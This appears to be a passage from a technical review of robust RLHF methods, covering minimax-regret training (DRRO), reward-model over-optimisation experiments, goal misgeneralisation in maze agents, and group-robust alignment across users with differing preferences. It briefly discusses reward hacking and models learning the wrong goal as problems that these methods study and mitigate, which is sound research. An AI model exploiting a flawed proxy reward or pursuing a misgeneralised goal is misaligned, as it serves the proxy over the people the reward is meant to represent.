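A KL divergence is zero only when the two policies match, so the highest possible value is $\lambda\log Z_r$, and the regret of $\pi$ is exactly $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_r)$. O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, proves the identity for decisions made over time, where the divergence is averaged over the states that the policy visits. That version has an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, but adding $\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward turns the bonus into the penalty. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from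 on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, point out the same equivalence for language models. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends it to a broad family of penalties, each with its own measure of divergence.

If we trained one model for each plausible reward, the minimax-regret policy would be the one that minimizes its largest KL divergence from any of those models. Geometrically, it is the centre of the group.

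Suppose the ambiguity set is a finite list of rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m$. Choosing the worst reward on the list is equivalent to choosing the worst set of weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$, since no weighted average can be lower than its lowest member. The minimax theorem then lets the adversary choose the weights first. Once they are fixed, the developer faces an ordinary RLHF problem with the averaged reward $r_w=\sum_i w_i r_i$, and the solution is $\pi^*_{r_w}$. The weights are the ones that solve

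$$\text{maximin:}\;\;\min_w\;\lambda\log Z_{r_w} \qquad\qquad \text{minimax regret:}\;\;\max_w\;\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\lambda\log Z_{r_i}-\lambda\log Z_{r_w}\Big]$$

Both criteria therefore amount to training on a weighted average of the same rewards, and they differ only in the weights. Minimax regret is equivalent to maximin after subtracting from each reward the best penalised value any policy can achieve under it. This subtraction also removes the additive constant that comparisons can't identify. Neither problem is hard to solve for a short list of rewards, because $\log Z_{r_w}$ is a convex function of the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) uses a similar reduction for maximin over objectives such as helpfulness and safety. Its method solves a convex problem for the worst-case weights and then computes the sampling policy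 from a formula.

The two-response example from the first section shows how much the weights can differ. Let $\lambda=1$, and let the reference policy give A and B equally often. A scores 6 more than B under reward 1 and 1 less under reward 2. With weight $w$ on reward 1, A's average lead is therefore $7w-1$, and the trained policy gives A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(7w-1)})$.

Every policy earns less under reward 2, and the penalty is the same under both rewards. Maximin therefore puts all the weight on reward 2 and gives A with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. For minimax regret, the benchmarks $\log Z_r$ are about 9.31 and 1.62, and the two regrets must be equal. The penalty cancels again, which leaves

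$$9.31-(4+6p)\;=\;1.62-(2-p)$$

and so $p\approx0.81$. The weight on reward 1 that produces this policy is about 0.35. Its worst-case regret, with the penalty included, is 0.64, compared with 3.81 for the maximin policy. Its worst-case value is 0.98, compared with 1.62.

A developer who averages over the rewards and gives reward 1 a probability of 35% would train the same policy as one who minimizes worst-case regret. Because of the KL penalty, averaging can produce a policy that mixes the two responses even when their average rewards differ.

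| Penalty $\lambda$ | Probability of A, maximin | Probability of A, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 86% |
| 1 | 27% | 81% |
| 5 | 45% | 62% |

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the two policies approach the unpenalised solutions, in which one always chooses B and the other chooses A six times in seven. As $\lambda$ grows, both approach the reference policy, so the choice of criterion matters less.

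For a finite list of rewards, the penalty also mostly solves the gibberish problem, because a string that the reference policy almost never writes needs a very large lead in the averaged reward to become likely. Disagreement among the rewards doesn't create that lead, since opposing scores tend to cancel, but an extremely high score on one reward still could.

These formulas describe the best policy, which real training may not reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO optimise approximations to the penalised objective. Tang and colleagues found that a standard policy-gradient method with a KL penalty failed to converge to $\pi^*_r$ in a small example where the responses came from the reference policy instead of the policy being trained. This happened even with one reward and no adversary.

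## Training a language model for worst-case regret

The water-filling rule gives a probability for every possible response to a prompt, but training samples only a few responses. Wang and colleagues therefore turn the DRRO objective into a small change to GRPO and compare the result with ordinary training and DRO.

### From the objective to a bonus

Leave aside GRPO's standardisation of rewards for a moment. The gradient that raises the expected proxy reward on a prompt is

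$$\nabla_\theta\sum_i \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\,\hat r_i \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The developer samples responses and pushes up the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. The same recipe works for any smooth function of the response probabilities, with the function's derivative with respect to $\pi_i$ in place of the score $\hat r_i$.

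The DRRO objective is the proxy value minus the highest uncovered reward, $\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)$. Raising the probability of the response with the highest uncovered reward shrinks the subtracted term, which adds $\delta$ to the objective's derivative with respect to that probability. Training therefore treats that response as if its score were $\hat r_i+\delta$ and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the previous section's three-response example, if the policy nearly always gives the first response, the second has the highest uncovered reward, so its score rises from 2 to 4. Training then moves probability to the second response until the policy reaches DRRO's split of three quarters and one quarter.

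DRO maximises $\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$. The gradient of this objective reduces the most likely response's score by $\delta$, whatever that score is. The DRO and DRRO corrections both favour less likely responses, but only DRRO uses the scores to decide which response to correct.

### Estimating a maximum from sixteen samples

The maximum in the DRRO objective runs over every string the model could write, and a training group contains perhaps 16 of them. The simplest fix is to give the whole bonus to whichever sampled response has the highest uncovered reward. Wang and colleagues call this the hard version. They object to it because the response with the true maximum may not be in the sample. Their main method replaces the maximum with a soft one. Writing $u_i=\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ for the uncovered reward,

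$$\max_i u_i \quad\text{becomes}\quad \tau\log\sum_i e^{u_i/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the maximum is. Differentiating now spreads the bonus $\delta$ over all responses, and response $i$ gets the share $e^{u_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}$. At a low temperature, nearly all of the bonus goes to the response with the highest uncovered reward.

The sum in the denominator still covers every string, but importance weighting can estimate it from a sample. The policy draws likely responses too often for the purpose, so the developer divides each sampled term by the probability of drawing it:

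$$\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{e^{u(y)/\tau}}{\pi(y)}\right] \;\approx\; \frac1G\sum_{l=1}^{G}\frac{e^{u_l/\tau}}{\pi_l}$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group.

Whole responses have minute probabilities. A hundred tokens (word fragments) at one half each give about $10^{-30}$, which is awkward for a computer to handle. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each probability by the group's total, so that the shares $p_1,\dots,p_G$ sum to one. They also scale the budget down from the total error over all $n$ possible responses to the total over a group, $\tilde\delta=\delta G/n$. The bonus for sampled response $k$ is then

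$$b_k \;=\; \tilde\delta\;\frac{e^{(\hat r_k-\tilde\delta p_k)/\tau}}{\frac1G\sum_{l}\,e^{(\hat r_l-\tilde\delta p_l)/\tau}/p_l}$$

GRPO uses $\hat r_k+b_k$ in place of the proxy reward and otherwise updates as usual. This adds very little computation because the model already computes the probabilities when it generates the responses.

Take a group of two responses with equal scores, a scaled budget of 5 and a temperature of 2.

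| Step | Likely response | Unlikely response |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward $\hat r$ | 2 | 2 |
| Share of probability $p$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Uncovered reward $\hat r-5p$ | −2 | 1 |
| Exponential of half that | 0.37 | 1.65 |
| Exponential divided by $p$ | 0.46 | 8.24 |
| Bonus | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| Reward used in training | 2.42 | 3.89 |

Plain GRPO would leave these two responses alone, since neither beats the other. DRRO shifts probability towards the unlikely one.

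The hard version would add 5 to the unlikely response, and DRO would take 5 off the likely one. In a group of two, though, standardisation turns any difference into +1 and −1, so all three methods make the same update here. They part when the scores differ. Suppose the likely response scores 4 and the unlikely one 0:

| Correction | Likely response | Unlikely response |
|---|---|---|
| Soft DRRO | 6.33 | 1.42 |
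| Hard DRRO | 9 | 0 |
| DRO | −1 | 0 |

Both versions of DRRO keep favouring the better response, while DRO pushes the policy towards one that scores 4 points lower. This matches the exact solutions for two responses with a gap of 4 and a budget of 5, where the optimal DRO policy splits evenly between the two and the optimal DRRO policy chooses the better one nine times in ten.

### How much of the theory survives sampling

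Wang and colleagues prove that the soft maximum is within $\tau\log n$ of the true one. For the $10^{470}$ strings from an earlier section and a temperature of 2, this bound is about 2,200 points, far more than any difference in score. A soft adversary on the full set of strings would put almost all its probability on gibberish, because most of the strings are gibberish. Wang and colleagues also bound the sampling error, but with 16 samples and 95% confidence, the bound applies only if the largest importance weight is at most 1.35 times the average. The weights of a language model's responses vary far more than that.

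The scaling step is also rough because it assumes that each sampled response has a probability of around $1/n$, as it would under a policy that writes strings at random. In the original units, the budget is $\tilde\delta$ divided by the total probability of the sampled group. A prompt with long answers therefore gets a vastly larger budget than a prompt with short ones, even though nobody has judged its scores to be less trustworthy.

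A more practical problem is that the soft bonus can become negligible. If the shares in the worked group change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.999 and 0.001, the bonuses fall to 0.0008 and 0.01. The importance weight makes the rare response represent a thousand others that the sample missed, so it gets only a thousandth of their joint bonus. With 16 equally scored responses and a budget of 40, no bonus can exceed 0.0007 if the rarest response is a million times less likely than the most common. Ratios this large are easy to reach, because if every token has probability one half, an answer 20 tokens longer than another is about a million times less likely. In such groups, soft DRRO is practically the same as GRPO unless the proxy scores are nearly identical. The paper doesn't report how large the bonuses were in its runs, so it is hard to tell how much they affected the results.

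### A budget that grows as the policy moves

A reward model should be most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and RLHF moves the policy away from them. Wang and colleagues therefore let the budget grow with the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\tilde\delta \;=\; \tilde\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The objective still has no KL penalty. The divergence only affects how much error the adversary may introduce, so the policy can diverge by any amount provided that it hedges more as the divergence grows.

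They justify the rule with an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. If $h(y)$ is the size of the proxy's error on response $y$, then for any $\kappa>0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[h(y)] \;\le\; \frac1\kappa\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\kappa h(y)}\big]\Big]$$

The last term depends only on the reference policy, so it is constant during training, and the limit on the average error rises in step with the divergence. The coefficient $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\kappa$. This argument is suggestive at best, because the inequality limits the error without implying that it grows. The inequality also concerns the average error on responses the policy gives, whereas the budget is a total over responses, regardless of how often the policy gives them.

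The reported runs use a simpler rule, which has no starting budget and sets $\tilde\delta$ to $\alpha$ times an estimate of the divergence averaged over the last 20 updates. Training therefore begins as ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha=10$, so a divergence of 32 gives a budget of about 320, or 20 points of error for each of the 16 responses in a group. Their other runs use a fixed budget of 40, or 2.5 points per response. Over a whole training run, the policies' average proxy reward rose by only 2 to 3 points, so 20 points seems too large to be an estimate of the proxy's error, and $\alpha$ is better thought of as a tuning parameter.

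### The experiment

The policy is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters. It writes responses of at most 128 tokens to the opening messages of conversations from HH-RLHF, a public collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy is a reward model of about 184 million parameters, and a separate, larger reward model serves as the "gold" evaluator in place of people. Wang and colleagues made the proxy by fine-tuning an existing reward model on 20,000 pairs of responses that the evaluator had labelled. Afterwards the two models gave the higher score to the same response in 85.7% of 5,000 new pairs.

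Each run made 300 updates, with 16 prompts per update and 16 responses per prompt. Every fifth update, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 512 held-out prompts. For each method, the table shows the highest evaluator score as a gain over the starting policy, averaged over five random seeds, with the proxy's gain and the KL divergence at the same point.

| Method | Peak evaluator gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL divergence |
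|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft with growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

(BSPO penalises responses unlike those in the reward model's data. InfoRM adds a penalty from a second reward model that compresses what it reads.)

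Soft DRRO beat GRPO by 0.16, or about 13%, and DRO came last, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism. They repeated the comparison with two other proxies. The first, the same small reward model without the fine-tuning, agreed with the evaluator on 73.6% of pairs, and the evaluator's scores showed stronger over-optimisation and larger differences between methods. The second, a model with 435 million parameters, agreed on 95.2%, and the methods finished close together, which makes sense because a nearly perfect proxy leaves little to correct. The paper only plots these results as curves, so it gives no number for DRRO's lead with the worst proxy, where protection mattered most. The large proxy and the evaluator are also both built on DeBERTa-v3-large, and may agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

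### What the 1.43 is evidence for

The ranking is weaker evidence about the two criteria than it seems. The closest match is between DRO and hard DRRO, the plain forms of worst-case value and worst-case regret, and hard DRRO did better, 1.17 to 0.79. Adding the soft assignment and the growing budget raised DRRO from 1.17 to 1.43, but Wang and colleagues report no version of DRO with either. Without them, DRRO did worse than GRPO and PPO, neither of which accounts for error in the reward.

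DRO's score is also suspiciously low. As the budget shrinks to zero, DRO turns into GRPO, which reached 1.27. DRO scored only 0.79, so this budget was too large for it, and a smaller one should have brought it at least close to GRPO. A large budget may do harm through the way GRPO standardises scores within a group. The paper doesn't write out its DRO update, but suppose it takes all 40 points off the most likely response in a group of 16. That alone gives the group a standard deviation of nearly 10. A one-point difference in proxy score between two other responses then becomes about a tenth of a unit after standardisation, while the penalised response ends up almost four units below average, however good it is. Hard DRRO also shrinks the differences between the other responses, but at least the response it singles out has a high score.

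*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) finds a related fault in GRPO itself, whose standardisation treats reliable and unreliable scores alike. To fix this, the paper uses an uncertainty-aware reward model, which reduced reward hacking in tests on three preference datasets. DRRO's budget also doesn't distinguish between reliable and unreliable scores within a group.

Tuning also favoured DRRO. Wang and colleagues tried about 40 combinations of budget, temperature and assignment rule for it, and describe no comparable search for the other methods. They reran the chosen setting for the final comparison, which limits the role of luck. The best $\alpha$ was the largest they tried, so they may not have found the best setting for DRRO either. They plot the spread between seeds but don't give it as a number, so it is hard to judge whether a lead of 0.16 is more than noise.

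The search relied on the evaluator. The evaluator's scores never entered a policy update, but they helped to set the initial guess for the budget and were used to choose the hyperparameters, and the evaluator had already labelled the proxy's training data. A company training a real model has no such evaluator. It could ask people to compare a pilot batch of responses, but comparisons don't measure how many points the proxy is off by. The paper also didn't put the two reward models on a common scale, and subtracting one model's points from the other's means little unless a point is worth the same in both. This weakens the paper's claim that soft DRRO had the smallest gap between proxy gain and evaluator gain (1.10, compared with 1.15 for PPO).

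The comparison also uses each policy's peak true reward, but a developer can't see when the true reward peaks. A fairer test of protection would be how far each policy had fallen by the 300th update. All the methods presented as protection, except soft DRRO, had lower peaks than plain GRPO, but some of them may have kept more of their gains.

The judge is a reward model and no person rated the answers, so the experiment shows only which policy a larger network scores higher. The setting is also small, with short replies from a model of half a billion parameters, and it doesn't show how the bonus would behave in a model hundreds of times larger. No replication or larger test appears to have come out between the paper's release in May 2026 and early October.

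Other methods build worst-case value into training differently, and they might have been stronger baselines for DRRO. *DRO–REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) applies DRO to over-optimisation when training on a fixed dataset of comparisons. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses DRO to guard against differences between the preferences in the training data and those of later users. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the term "regret", but its aim differs from DRRO's. Its training method assumes that people's choices between responses reflect regret. The paper reports better results than methods in the family of direct preference optimisation, but that isn't evidence about minimax regret.

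### Minimax regret when the situation is uncertain

Reinforcement learning researchers have used minimax regret more in problems where the reward is known but the environment the agent will face is not. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design, in which a program builds training environments and an agent learns to act in them. The program searches for environments where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret.

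*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) applies this idea to language models. A creator writes new prompts and a solver learns to answer them. The paper favours regret as the creator's target because it leads to prompts that are hard but solvable. A creator that minimised the solver's reward could keep writing impossible prompts, and the solver would learn nothing from them. Regret avoids this because it excludes unavoidable losses. But the method depends on a sound reward. If the proxy overrates some odd kind of answer, prompts that invite such answers will also seem to leave a lot of room for improvement.

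*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful test. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The paper's standard example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, and the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

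Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that maximises average return and stops within 0.01 of the optimum can produce this mouse. It then fails in a world where the cheese can be anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general, and prove that minimax regret avoids it. The mouse can see the maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, and so in any mixture of mazes it meets later.

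This proof does not apply to RLHF, because a language model can't observe which reward function is the true one. No single policy is best under all of them, so some regret is unavoidable. Minimising worst-case regret therefore requires a language model to compromise between reward functions, which the mouse does not have to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare, telling situations, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. Their results support using regret to find neglected situations, but only indirectly support using it as a defence against a faulty reward.

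They trained agents in three simulated mazes: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the third, most training mazes had few keys and many chests, so hoarding keys did no harm until the numbers were reversed. They varied the share of training mazes in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour from 0.001% to 10%, and tested every agent only on mazes of this kind.

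Ordinary training, which samples mazes at random, learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were telling in the corner and key settings, and about 1% in the dish setting. The regret-based methods needed fewer, and in the corner setting all of them succeeded at 1%. The best one makes new mazes by editing high-regret ones. When given the exact best possible return, it succeeded in all three settings at every share of telling mazes above zero. With no telling mazes, it could succeed only if its edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that maximin can produce the wrong goal when some mazes offer every policy only a low return.

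Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) notes that the optimal policy isn't available for comparison, so training has to approximate regret. The usual estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a maze minus its current return. This estimate failed in the key mazes. The informative ones had few chests, and the agent rarely did well in them by chance, so the estimate missed how much better it could have done. As a result, the designer concentrated on the wrong mazes, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. DRRO's sampled maximum is open to a similar error. If the policy almost never writes the best answer to a prompt, that answer won't appear among 16 samples and can't receive a bonus.

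## When users disagree with one another

So far we have assumed that one reward function is true and the developer doesn't know which. But a deployed language model serves many people, and their rewards can differ. If one user wants brief answers and another wants detailed ones, both rewards are true, and collecting more comparisons won't rule out either.

### The average user

As the first section mentioned, Wang and colleagues begin with users who have different rewards, but only the average enters their calculation. Each member of their ambiguity set is a probability distribution $P$ over reward functions, which describes a possible population. A policy's value in that population is its value under the average reward $\bar r_P$:

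$$J_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]=J_{\bar r_P}(\pi)$$

The value of the hindsight-best policy also depends only on $\bar r_P$, so a policy has the same regret in any two populations with the same average.

If a population lies within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the proxy, its average reward is also within $\delta$ of the proxy, because the size of the average error is never more than the average size of the errors. Conversely, any reward within $\delta$ of the proxy is the average of a population whose members all share that reward. The possible average rewards are therefore exactly the single rewards considered in the earlier sections, those with $\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_p\le\delta$.

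Suppose everyone scores response X at 5, while nine users in ten score response Y at 6 and the tenth scores it at −4. Both responses average 5, so DRRO treats them alike at every budget. If the majority's score for Y rises to 6.5, Y's average becomes 5.45. With an exact proxy and a budget of zero, DRRO then always gives Y, so one user in ten always gets a response they score at −4. A larger budget makes the policy hedge against errors in the averages, but the −4 still counts only through Y's average. The same is true of DRO, because it uses the same $J_P$.

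Averaging makes sense if people disagree because some of them are mistaken. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. They assume one ideal objective and $M$ sources of feedback, such as annotators or reward models. Over $K$ rounds of training, each source's choice probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\omega$. The best achievable total regret is $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, up to constants and logarithms.

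With 25 annotators and 10,000 rounds, the square root of rounds divided by annotators is 20. But if an annotator's taste shifts every choice probability by 0.1, the deviations add up to 1,000, and recruiting more annotators doesn't reduce that term. The theory suits errors that stay small in total, but a lasting difference in taste makes $\omega$ grow as fast as the number of rounds.

### Whose regret to minimise

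If the differences are real, the developer has to decide whose regret counts. Let $w_u$ be the share of users with reward $r_u$, and $\bar r$ the average reward. The average of the users' regrets is then

$$\sum_u w_u\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_{r_u}(\pi')-J_{r_u}(\pi)\Big]=\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_{\bar r}(\pi')-J_{\bar r}(\pi)\Big]+G$$

$$G=\sum_u w_u\max_{\pi'}J_{r_u}(\pi')-\max_{\pi'}J_{\bar r}(\pi')$$

The bracket on the right is the regret on the average reward. The constant $G$ is what users lose on average because they all share one policy. It does not depend on $\pi$, so minimising either kind of regret selects the policy with the highest average value, as it did when the developer averaged over uncertain rewards. Minimising the largest regret of any user can select a different policy.

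In the two-response example, let reward 1 belong to one user and reward 2 to another, and count them equally:

| Policy | Average value | Regret on the average reward | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A with probability 6/7 | 5.14 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Always B | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |

If the developer knows nothing about the shares $w_u$ and plans for the worst mix of users, that mix consists entirely of whichever user has the largest regret. Minimax regret over every possible mix therefore protects the worst-affected user. DRRO could do the same if its budget were large enough to include each user's own reward, but a budget that reflects only the proxy's error about the average may not be large enough.

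### The worse-off user and the user with more at stake

User 1 scores A at 10 and B at 4, and user 2 scores A at 1 and B at 2. The maximin rule, usually called max-min when applied to people, always gives B here. Compared with always getting A, user 2 gains 1 point and user 1 loses 6. Minimax regret gives A six times in seven, which leaves each user about 0.86 points short of their best score on average. Their losses are equal, but user 1 gets their preferred response six times as often as user 2.

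A defender of max-min would say that user 2 is worse off whatever the model does, and so has the stronger claim to even a small gain. A defender of minimax regret would reply that the choice of policy doesn't cause scores that are low under both responses. The developer can only decide which user gives up points, and user 1 loses 6 under B while user 2 loses only 1 under A. If user 2's scores are low because the model writes badly in that user's language, B barely helps, and training the model on that language would help far more.

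The argument for each rule depends on an assumption about how to compare people. For max-min, the levels of their scores must be comparable, so that user 2 with a score of 2 is really worse off than user 1 with a score of 4. For minimax regret, the scores must share a common unit, so that user 1's 6 points outweigh user 2's single point. People's choices between responses don't determine each person's zero and only partly reveal the unit, so max-min's assumption is harder to support with RLHF data. Dividing each person's scores by their range, as in the earlier rescaling, treats everyone's preference as equally strong, which no comparison can confirm.

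Neither rule depends on how many users have each reward. Max-min gives B even if only one user out of a million has reward 2. Compared with A, that user gains 1 point and every other user loses 6. Minimax regret gives A six times in seven even if 99% of users prefer B.

Under both rules, people who report their own scores can also gain by exaggerating. User 1 can claim that B is worth 0, and max-min then gives A two times in eleven. User 2 can multiply both scores by ten, and minimax regret then gives A only three times in eight. Asking people to compare responses instead makes exaggeration harder, but it also hides how strongly honest people feel.

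### The max-min methods of 2024

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied max-min to groups of users. They define a group's alignment gap, which is its regret under ordinary RLHF, as the highest value any policy could reach under that group's reward minus the value of the policy that ordinary RLHF produces, with the KL penalty included in both. They prove a lower bound on this gap that rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. Their remedy, however, maximises the lowest group value, and the gap does not appear in its objective.

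The method starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward and makes a PPO update for that cluster.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was mild, since one review can satisfy both groups.

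The larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The table gives win rates against the untrained model on three datasets, as judged by GPT-4.

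| Training | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 54.0%, 56.0% | 45.1%, 46.0%, 45.0% |
| One reward model, groups equal | 56.0%, 53.7%, 55.9% | 52.0%, 54.0%, 52.6% |
| Max-min | 57.5%, 54.5%, 57.8% | 60.0%, 56.0%, 55.6% |

The minority gained about 10 to 15 points over the unbalanced run, and the majority lost nothing. With only 50 test prompts, each answer counts for about 2 points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

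An arbitrary offset in one reward model could also determine which cluster the algorithm treats as worst off, as with the minimum of an ensemble. The alignment gap suggests a fix. The developer could train a policy on each cluster's reward alone, record the value it reaches, and then always train the shared policy for the cluster furthest below its recorded value. The offsets cancel, and this minimises the largest group regret, but it requires one extra training run per cluster. No published method appears to do this for a single language model policy shared by all groups.

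Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, dispense with reward models. They use direct preference optimisation and minimise the training loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\;\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g)$$

where $\mathcal D_g$ holds the comparisons from group $g$. The algorithm raises the weight of groups with high accumulated loss. (The paper also abbreviates its method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with the GRPO of the earlier sections.)

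The prompt includes the user's group, so the model can answer each group differently, which removes most of the conflict between them. Ramesh and colleagues note that the max-min problem then has the same ideal solution as ordinary training. The weighting helps only because data are limited and the groups share one network. The researchers report little advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

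They tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B. A version built on a related loss gave the worst-off country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training did. However, the test treated each country's most popular answer as correct, so it ignored minorities within countries. In simulations with two groups, they also measured worst-group regret, the largest gap between the true reward of the best response and that of the policy's top-ranked response. The group-robust methods reduced this regret, although they hadn't trained on it directly.

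A group can have a high loss even when no policy would serve it better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the objective controls the largest loss, and a group below the maximum may still be far from its own best. Suppose one group's members choose at random. No policy can bring their loss below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If another group has a loss of 0.5 that could fall to 0.2, the maximum stays at 0.69 either way, so the improvement doesn't change the objective. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss would fix this, just as regret removed the cost of the storm in Sanabria's example.

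Brodkey and colleagues describe a later method, by Latham and Moharrami (2026), that keeps protected groups above fixed minimum levels of welfare. Within that limit, it maximises average welfare, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Someone has to choose the minimum levels, and that choice again depends on where each group's zero is set.

### How much average welfare comparisons can lose

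Even a developer who cares only about the average may not achieve it, because comparisons conceal how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio. Write $W(\pi)$ for the average utility of policy $\pi$ across users. A training method's distortion is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

$$\frac{\max_{\pi'}W(\pi')}{W(\pi_{\text{trained}})}$$

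If the distortion is 2, users may get only half the average utility they could have had. Regret is the difference between those two averages rather than their ratio. Unlike regret, the ratio depends on where the utility scale puts zero. For example, the ratio of 0.2 to 0.1 is 2, but adding 1 to both lowers it to about 1.09. Gölz and colleagues address this by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

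Users choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by a number $\beta$. At $\beta=5$, a user who gives one response a utility of 1 and another 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Suppose about 20% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. The special response has an average utility of about 0.20, and the others about 0.08. Yet users as a whole split almost evenly between any two responses, because the majority's many weak preferences balance the minority's strong ones. If the shares are set to make the split exactly even, no method that gets one comparison from each user can tell which response is special.

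Constructions like this prove that, when there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta=1$, 2.53 at $\beta=5$ and 5.00 at $\beta=10$.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that no rival within the allowed KL divergence beats more than half the time. The proof bounds the probability that a user with utilities $u$ prefers $y$ to $z$:

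$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big[\tfrac14\,u(y)-\ell\,u(z)\big],\qquad \ell=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}-\frac12\Big)$$

Let $y$ come from the Nash policy and $z$ from the policy with the highest average utility, and average over users and responses. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, and $1/(4\ell)$ equals the bound above.

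| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | between about $\beta$ and order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially in $\beta$ |

(The table is for large $\beta$. RLHF's distortion can even be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not independent draws.)

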